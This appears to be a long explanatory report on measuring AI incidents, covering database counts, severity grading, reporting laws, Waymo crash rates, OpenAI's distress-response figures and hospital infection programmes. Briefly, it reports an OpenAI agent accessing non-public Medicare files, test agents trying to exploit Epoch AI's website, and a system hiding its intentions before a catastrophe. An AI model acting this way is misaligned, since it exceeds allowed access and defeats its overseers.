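Editors have also been adding records faster. The numbers below come from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), its February 2026 and August 2026 successors, and the newest record on the database's home page in mid-November. Each incident receives the next number in a series, which makes it possible to work out the periods in between. (Editors sometimes retire a number when they merge two records, so the figures are approximate.)

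| When editors added the records | New records |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 |

This increase reflects how much material the editors processed, not a rapid rise in harm. At least 15 of the 148 records from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Dividing the number of records by population would make Kosovo look like one of the most dangerous places in the world for AI incidents. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

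Until November 2024, the OECD's monitor used older machine learning techniques to identify incidents. The OECD has been reclassifying those earlier events with its current method, so its past figures can also change. Until it finishes, a chart covering periods before and after November 2024 combines counts from two methods.

### Severity and kinds of harm

A count gives a fatal crash the same weight as an embarrassing fake photograph. Grading incidents by severity would help, but according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), there was no agreed standard for what made an incident "serious."

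MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how well people and language models can grade incidents. The tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database across ten types of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. For the test, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the same ten incidents. MIT compared their ratings using a version of Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that punishes large disagreements more than small ones:

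*agreement = 1 − (sum of squared differences ÷ sum expected by chance)*

If one reviewer gives a 2 and the other a 3, the squared difference is 1, and if they give a 1 and a 4, it is 9. The reviewers' agreement score on severity was 0.31, so their disagreement, measured this way, was 69% as large as chance alone would produce.

When MIT compared language models' grades with those the reviewers settled on after discussion, several models matched or beat this score. That makes automated grading practical, but matching two people who often disagree is an easy standard to meet, and the test was very small. Until someone repeats it with more incidents and reviewers, claims that AI incidents are becoming more or less severe rest on weak evidence.

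Other researchers avoid part of the problem by collecting a single type of incident. Paeth and colleagues mention the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which covers fake media about politics, and the Database of AI Litigation, which covers court cases. Specialists can apply one definition consistently and notice details that a general editor would miss. Their totals are better evidence about that type of incident, although a count of lawsuits also depends on whether people are willing to sue and can afford to.

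### The delay between event and record

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed incidents months after they happened. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. Anthropic disclosed events in July that went back to April, and Google confirmed events from May in September.

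A search of the databases in July for June's incidents would have found nothing about the Medicare files. Editors of the AI Incident Database would probably date the event to June, when it happened, while the OECD's software would probably date it to September, when it would pick it up from news coverage.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about two months to learn what its agent had done, and about another month to tell the government. Better monitoring of AI agents, which is a subject of safety research, could shorten the first delay. The second depends on the company's decisions and the law. Better monitoring will also raise the incident count if it reveals otherwise hidden incidents.

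Incidents can enter a database quickly when the victim notices them and is willing to publish an account. In late October 2026, AI agents in a test conducted by the company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI published an account, and the AI Incident Database had a record of it by mid-November. Many victims lack the skill to detect such an attempt and would not want to publicise it.

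Editors also need time to process events. The August 2026 roundup left out several late-July events involving AI agents because the editors processed them after its cutoff.

### What mandatory reporting changes

Both collections mostly omit incidents that nobody has made public. A law can require a company that knows about an incident to report it to an authority, even if no journalist hears of it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and helping insurers estimate risk.

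The main laws differ in who must report, how fast and from when:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring | Usually 15 days after learning of it, less for deaths | Postponed with the other high-risk duties, to December 2027 or August 2028 |
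| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

No authority appears to have published a count under these laws yet. California's emergency services office is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

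Those summaries will probably contain far fewer incidents than the public databases. California's law covers a short list of "critical safety incidents", mainly those involving death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. A deepfake of a celebrity selling a fake cure would not qualify, and unauthorised access to government files might not either. If the state reported three incidents in a year and the AI Incident Database recorded several hundred, both totals could be correct.

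The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident. In a case like the Medicare one, a 15-day limit could have shortened the wait between August and September, but not the two months before it. A company that barely monitors its systems has less to report than one that monitors them carefully, so a reporting duty works better if the law also requires monitoring.

New laws requiring companies to report incidents will make official counts jump, even if no one is less safe. If companies had been keeping 50 incidents a year to themselves and a law made them report all 50, the count would go from 0 to 50. An evaluator would have to treat the first year or two under each law as a new baseline.

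### When more reports are a good sign

In safety-conscious industries, a high number of reports can be a sign that people are doing their jobs well. The AI Incident Database takes aviation as its model and says air travel is safe partly because the industry constantly examines its own failures. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, usually without a penalty from the regulator. Many of these reports describe errors that hurt nobody, so investigators have a chance to fix a problem before it causes a crash.

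In the 1990s the researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing units and found more recorded medication errors in those with better leadership, probably because nurses there felt safer admitting their mistakes. Ranking the units by recorded errors would have put some of the best ones at the bottom.

An honest AI company could easily look worse than a secretive one in incident counts, just as it can in trust surveys.

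If more incidents mean better reporting and fewer incidents mean safer systems, no result could ever count against the companies or the researchers. Better reporting is useful as an explanation for a rise only if it can be tested. If reporting has improved, most of the additional incidents should be minor ones and near misses, since people were already more likely to report deaths. The time between event and report should fall, and companies should disclose a larger share of incidents themselves before a journalist or a victim does.

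Suppose a database goes from 100 incidents to 200 in a year. If the number of incidents with serious injuries stays at 10, better reporting is a plausible explanation for the increase. If that number rises to 20, this explanation is much less convincing, and the burden of proof should be on anyone who claims that nothing has got worse.

This check works better for aviation than for AI. Investigators rarely overlook a plane crash, but years may pass before anyone connects a suicide to a chatbot or a denied benefit claim to an algorithm. A rise in recorded deaths linked to AI could therefore still reflect better detection. The check also needs reliable severity grades, which MIT's two reviewers could not supply.

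### What the record covers best and worst

The incidents most likely to be recorded are public from the start. Atherton sorted the 148 records from May to July 2026 by theme:

| Theme | Records |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in legal, news and other formal documents | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
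| Privacy, reputation and other fake media | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Government power and automated decisions by institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Incident databases are a good source of examples of incidents that are easy to notice, and a researcher can learn a lot from how they happened. A fake video of a politician is made to be seen, and a robotaxi that drives into a flooded road is hard to hide. Invented citations appear in court files that anyone can read, and judges sometimes punish the lawyers responsible.

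Coverage is poorest where harm happens privately or looks like routine administration. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies and spectacular events, and to underrepresent harm to marginalised groups and harm inside private organisations. Only five records concern jobs, prices and profiling, almost certainly more because people rarely discover such harm than because it rarely occurs.

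Harm spread thinly over many people is also hard to record. Paeth and colleagues point out that a chatbot with millions of users can harm thousands of them even if it rarely makes things up. Editors can't create a record for each one, and most victims never come forward. Recommendation systems may reinforce inequality or spread misinformation without harming any single person in a way they could describe to a journalist. If a study finds only a statistical pattern, with no identifiable event, editors file it as an "issue", which isn't counted as an incident.

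The mix of incidents also limits how well the total can measure the effect of safety research. Scams, political manipulation and sexual images make up 64 of the 148 records, or 43%. In most of these cases a person deliberately used AI to deceive or abuse someone, often with a tool that worked as its makers intended. Research on preventing misuse might reduce these cases, but research on making models more accurate would not. A safety team that halved dangerous medical errors in a popular chatbot might spare thousands of people without changing the count in either database, because hardly any of those errors had been recorded.

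## Incident rates, and whether research lowered them

As in the earlier example of the medical chatbot, growing use can keep the number of incidents from falling even when the error rate falls. An incident rate accounts for this by dividing the number of incidents by exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Exposure is usually miles driven for driverless cars, and might be conversations, messages or users for chatbots.

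### From a count to a rate

Three quantities determine how many incidents end up in a database:

*recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × chance that an incident is recorded*

Most safety research aims to reduce the second quantity. Some of it, such as work on monitoring AI agents, also increases the third.

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55%, from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025. What this implies about danger depends on exposure and recording, and nobody has measured either for AI as a whole. The assumptions in this table are purely illustrative:

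| Use of AI | Share of incidents recorded | Implied change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Unchanged | Fell 22% |
| Grew 30% | Unchanged | Rose 20% |
| Unchanged | Rose from 10% to 15% | Rose 4% |
| Doubled | Rose from 10% to 15% | Fell 48% |

In the first row, recorded incidents grew 1.55-fold while use doubled, so incidents per use fell to 0.78 of their earlier level (1.55 ÷ 2). In the third row, the share of incidents that were recorded rose from 10% (233 of 2,330) to 15% (362 of about 2,413), so nearly all of the increase in recorded incidents comes from better recording. All four rows are plausible enough to defend.

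AP-NORC found that daily chatbot use among Americans had nearly doubled since 2024, which gives some idea of how fast exposure is growing. But this finding doesn't show how much each person uses a chatbot or what for, and it leaves out the rest of the world.

An incident rate makes sense only for one kind of incident and the kind of use that can cause it. The database includes cloned voices, invented legal citations and robotaxi crashes, so a single rate for all of it wouldn't be meaningful, even with a perfect figure for AI use. If the rate were incidents per chatbot conversation, for example, more people asking chatbots for recipes would lower it.

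### What a few events can show

Serious incidents are rare, so even a good rate may depend on very few of them. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to write 3,000 discharge letters and finds no dangerous errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* letters is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a trial of *n* letters finds no dangerous ones, statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous letters at about 3 ÷ *n*, because a rate that high would still produce a trial with none 5% of the time. For 3,000 letters, the rate could therefore be as high as 1 in 1,000, and a hospital group that sends 100,000 letters a year might send 100 dangerous ones. The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed an error in the trial and that later letters resemble the first 3,000.

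Small counts also make changes hard to interpret. Suppose serious incidents fall from 20 one year to 10 the next, and exposure stays the same. If the danger hadn't changed, each of the 30 incidents would have been equally likely to happen in either year, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time (two-sided p = 0.10). The data are compatible with anything from a fall in risk of about three-quarters to a slight rise. If incidents had instead halved from 40 to 20, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

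These calculations treat incidents as independent, but AI incidents often aren't. One faulty update to a popular chatbot could harm dozens of people in a week, and the next year's count would then be lower just because no such update occurred. Real counts therefore vary more than the formula implies, and even a fall from 40 to 20 might be due to chance.

Catastrophes are too rare for counts to show whether research made them less likely. Ten years without one leave a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the annual risk, and lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 years without one. Showing that research had halved the risk would require dozens of catastrophes. At a risk of 1% a year, 40 catastrophes would take about 4,000 years.

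Researchers can count events that are more common than catastrophes and might lead to one, such as AI agents getting into systems without permission. A fall in the rate of these break-ins would be good in itself, but it would be evidence about catastrophes only to the extent that a catastrophe would start the same way. A highly capable system that was hiding its intentions might not commit any small break-ins before causing a catastrophe.

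### Driverless cars, the best-measured case

Crashes are easier to count than most AI incidents because they cause physical damage and injuries. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Police reports and estimates of total traffic show how often human drivers crash in the same places.

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service, and its researchers have compared the cars with human drivers in a series of peer-reviewed papers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest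 reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo has since applied the methods of those papers to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The company publishes this update on its website, not in a journal:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
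| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

(The intervals here follow from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the benchmark as exact.)

The figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault. The last row is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Even with so few crashes, the difference is too large for chance to explain.

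Most of the difficulty lies in building the benchmark. Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and traffic estimates from the counties where the company operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which excludes freeways, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also have to count vehicles rather than crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo's per-vehicle rate would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

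For injury crashes, the researchers also adjust the benchmark for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. This correction favours Waymo and comes from national data, which may not fit Phoenix or Los Angeles. Even without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer.

### Outside checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, describes its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo and other companies filed between 2021 and 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with events such as those in which the automation was off. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

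Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. The rate per mile was 68% lower than for human drivers in the same places, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75% if the human benchmark is exact. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, but IIHS relied on crash reports and mileage supplied by Waymo, and Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

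The results varied widely between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's lower figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

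Streetsblog USA also objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less so for a careful driver deciding whether to take one. If a passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the robotaxi may not have prevented any crash.

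The comparison also covers limited conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its data include little or no driving in snow, and that the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, though people crash more late at night. The comparison therefore understates the cars' safety if they do an unusual amount of late-night driving, and overstates it if they do unusually little.

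Waymo's authorship is a less serious problem because anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes behind each figure and repeat the work. It is more worrying that companies must report crashes but not miles. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others. A company with a poor record has good reason to keep its mileage private, so Waymo's results shouldn't be taken as typical of driverless cars.

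*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types because mileage data are missing. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars are relatively good at intersections. This method works for every company that files reports, but it can't measure overall safety, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix.

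Public incident records are much less precise. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. For the four years with mileage data from California, the monthly count was flat while incidents per million miles declined. The paper concludes that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. That is probably right, but the decline has a p-value of 0.274, so the rate may not have changed. Companies reported the 736 crashes in IIHS's study over only four years, so the public records must have missed most of them.

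### Why chatbots and agents have no such figures

Chatbots have no standard unit of use like the miles driven in car crash rates. A developer could divide incidents by messages, conversations or weekly users, and each would give a different rate. A message about a cake recipe also carries less risk than one about mixing medicines, so the developer would have to sort conversations by subject before counting them.

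Incident rates are even harder to interpret for agents, because the length of their tasks keeps changing. Suppose an agent causes one incident per 1,000 ten-minute tasks, and a new version causes half as many incidents per hour but works for ten hours at a time. Each task is now 60 times as long, so incidents per task rise 30-fold, and the agent seems much more dangerous by that measure even though its hourly rate has halved. Incidents per piece of finished work might be a better measure for a customer who wants a particular job done.

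A chatbot's developer also doesn't learn when a user follows bad advice and takes the wrong dose the next morning, whereas a car's sensors record a collision. There is no human error rate to compare with either, because nobody records how often friends, websites or doctors give the same bad advice.

AI companies know how many conversations they handle and could publish the number by subject, as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive. Outside researchers could then combine those numbers with hospital or court records to estimate at least a few rates, though they would still have to work out which of the harms in those records involved a chatbot.

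### OpenAI's figures on people in distress

Developers sometimes publish failure rates from real use, and the most detailed example concerns mental health. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). Later that month, OpenAI reported that the model's responses now fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

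OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated failure rates in real conversations and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. Both of these compared the update with the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge more than 1,800 responses, but they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model.

| Subject | Failures in real use | Failures judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests |
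|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Down 65% | Down 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Down 65% | Down 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | Down about 80% | Down 42% | 50%, then 97% |

In the automated tests on psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8% of responses, a relative reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real use, and the clinicians' assessments showed a 39% reduction. The three figures can't be compared directly, because the older models, the conversations and the graders differed. But reporting only the automated result would make the improvement look much larger than reporting only the clinicians' result.

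All three measures improved for all three subjects, which is decent evidence that the model came closer to the behaviour OpenAI wanted. It is harder to say how much safer users became, because OpenAI gives only relative reductions for real use, so readers can't tell how common the failures were before or after the update.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users.

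OpenAI defined the failures, chose the conversations and ran the tests. More than 170 outside clinicians from a network it had assembled helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on its approach. OpenAI calls the graders independent, but they belonged to the same network that helped to shape the standard. They agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the responses were unacceptable, two clinicians who guessed would agree 50% of the time.

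Outsiders couldn't check the main claim because the conversations are private, for good reason, and OpenAI didn't state in the announcement how many it sampled or how it graded them. An auditor bound by confidentiality could have regraded a random sample without making any conversations public.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It also accepts some false alarms to detect more of the conversations that matter. It cautions that later figures may not be comparable with these because its definitions and tools will keep changing. A reader comparing the October 2025 results with a later announcement could therefore mistake a change in measurement for a change in the model.

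OpenAI also measured only the model's responses, not what users did next. The announcement is therefore evidence that the model behaves better, but not yet that fewer people are harmed. A better answer may make a distressed person more likely to call a helpline or a friend, and that very likely helps in some cases.

### Measuring the same thing twice

Before crediting research with a reduction, an evaluator needs to know that the rate really fell, which requires defining the rate the same way before and after the change. Suppose a company's software flags 1,000 conversations as possibly dangerous, of which 300 really are, and its chatbot responds badly in 60. The failure rate is 6% of flagged conversations. The company then improves the software, which now flags 400 conversations, including the same 300. The chatbot still responds badly in 60, but the failure rate is now 15%.

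A company can keep a sample of old conversations and grade it again whenever it changes its definition of an incident or its grading software. Any difference between the sample's old and new scores shows how much of the apparent change in the incident rate comes from measurement.

The evaluator then needs an estimate of what would have happened without the research. Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't provide one, because it measures the effect of the whole product, and a robotaxi with no safety research behind it would probably not be on the road. Comparing the cars with their own earlier versions would be more useful. In one worked example, Waymo counts 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The total to June 2026 implies about 46 more in the next 200 million miles, so the rate roughly halved, from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. The human benchmark barely changed, which suggests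 that the cars didn't simply move to easier roads.

A fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Waymo changed its software many times over those miles, and may also have changed its vehicles and how it ran the service. The crash totals can't show which change mattered, or whether any of them came from published research. Medicine has had this problem for much longer, and two hospital programmes show how misleading a falling rate can be.

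### Catheter infections in Michigan

Patients in intensive care often need a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria that get in can cause a deadly bloodstream infection. In a project led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, intensive care units, nearly all of them in Michigan, adopted five practices known to prevent these infections. Staff washed their hands, wore full protective clothing, cleaned the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, avoided placing catheters in the groin where possible, and removed catheters once patients no longer needed them. They also used a checklist, and colleagues could stop anyone who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

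Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, counting each day a patient had a catheter as one catheter-day. AI incident data lack a comparable measure of exposure. The analysis covered 103 ICUs and 375,757 catheter-days. Within 18 months, the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections to 1.4, and the median from 2.7 to zero.

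A median of zero partly reflects the small number of infections expected in each unit, so it is weak evidence that the problem had nearly disappeared. A typical unit had 511 catheter-days in a three-month period before the project. At a true rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average 0.7 infections per period and record none in about half of them. The 82% fall in the mean is better evidence, although not all the same units reported at the start and the end. The reduction was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

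The study had no comparison group and no infection data from units outside the project. Every unit wanted to take part and to choose when to start, so the researchers couldn't assign starting dates at random. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before they began, mostly because they started straight away.

Pronovost and colleagues still had good reasons to think the project worked. Units started at different times, so a seasonal explanation is less likely. The rate kept falling for 18 months, and they saw no similar large falls outside Michigan. Among the 53 units with continuous data from before the start, the reduction was even larger by the end. Only 19% of the hospitals had chlorhexidine in their catheter kits when the project began, and 84% stocked it six weeks after the researchers wrote to hospital chief executives. But the researchers didn't check whether staff followed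 the five practices, and they couldn't tell which of the five mattered most.

### The same idea in England

England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan. More than 200 intensive care units joined in stages, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison for those that had already started. Evaluators call this a stepped design, and it is useful when everyone will eventually get a programme, because only the order has to differ. The organisers didn't choose the order at random.

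In a simple before-and-after comparison, the programme succeeded. The infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly matching Michigan's final figure.

But the staggered start showed that infections had already been falling in units that had not yet joined. Each new group of units joined with a rate close to what the previous group had reached after its training. The decline didn't speed up after the training. The programme didn't target infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care, yet these fell at much the same pace.

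Something else was probably reducing infections across English hospitals. The government had issued guidance on catheters in 2007, other safety campaigns were under way, and many hospitals had already switched to better skin disinfectant. According to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnographic study of the programme, staff knew and widely used the recommended practices in every unit where researchers observed care, including two outside the programme. In 11 of the 17 participating units studied, the main or only response to the programme was a new system for collecting data, so the programme seems to have changed how those units counted infections more than how they cared for patients.

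The infection counts also had problems. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later report on national monitoring, notes that detection, diagnosis and reporting varied substantially between units. Doctors confirm these infections with a blood test, and a unit that rarely tests will find few of them. In a sample of 17 units, the one that tested most did about eight times as many tests per patient-day as the one that tested least. Units also reported their own figures and knew that others were watching.

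Matching Michigan may still have reduced infections. Its materials were on a public website from the start, so units waiting to join may have adopted them early. That would have lowered infections in the comparison group, and the stepped design would have understated the programme's effect.

The result doesn't prove that the Michigan project failed either. Its success was famous by 2009 and may have contributed to the decline in England. The five practices could have saved many English patients even if the programme built to promote them added little. People who fund AI safety should therefore judge the value of a research result separately from the effect of any particular project to spread it.

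### A fair test for a safety method

A large AI company could run a better experiment than either hospital programme, and more quickly. As in the trust experiment described earlier, it would give the new safety method to a randomly chosen half of its users. The effect is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

*effect = change with the method − change without it*

Suppose dangerous answers fall from 10 to 6 per 10,000 medical conversations among users with the new method. Among the other users they fall from 10 to 8, because the company also improved its search tool for everyone. Using a before-and-after comparison, we would estimate that the method prevented 4 dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations, rather than the 2 we would estimate from the experiment.

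A popular chatbot would quickly supply enough conversations for this comparison. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the company would need about 500,000 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate. People couldn't read a million conversations, so software would have to pick out the likely failures, and trained graders could then check those without knowing which group each came from.

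A trial that withholds a safer model from half of the users is hard to justify if the company already knows that the method works. If it doesn't know, the new version might be worse, and a trial protects users from that too. Companies that release updates gradually already have users waiting for the new version, and could choose the order at random with little extra effort.

To credit outside research, an evaluator would also have to show that the company's method came from it. The best evidence would be a record, written when engineers made the change, that names the paper, describes what they changed because of it, and gives the release date. Without such a record, the experiment shows that the method works but not that the researchers deserve credit for it.

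Comparisons between companies are weaker, and they can fail as the English comparison did. If every major developer adopts a good method within a few months of its publication, failure rates will fall everywhere and no company will look better than its rivals, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the method had no effect. Adoption dates can help if the developers disclose them. If each company's failures fell soon after it adopted the method, and not before, the method is a likely cause. If failures were already falling at the same speed, as infections were in England, the method probably isn't the cause.
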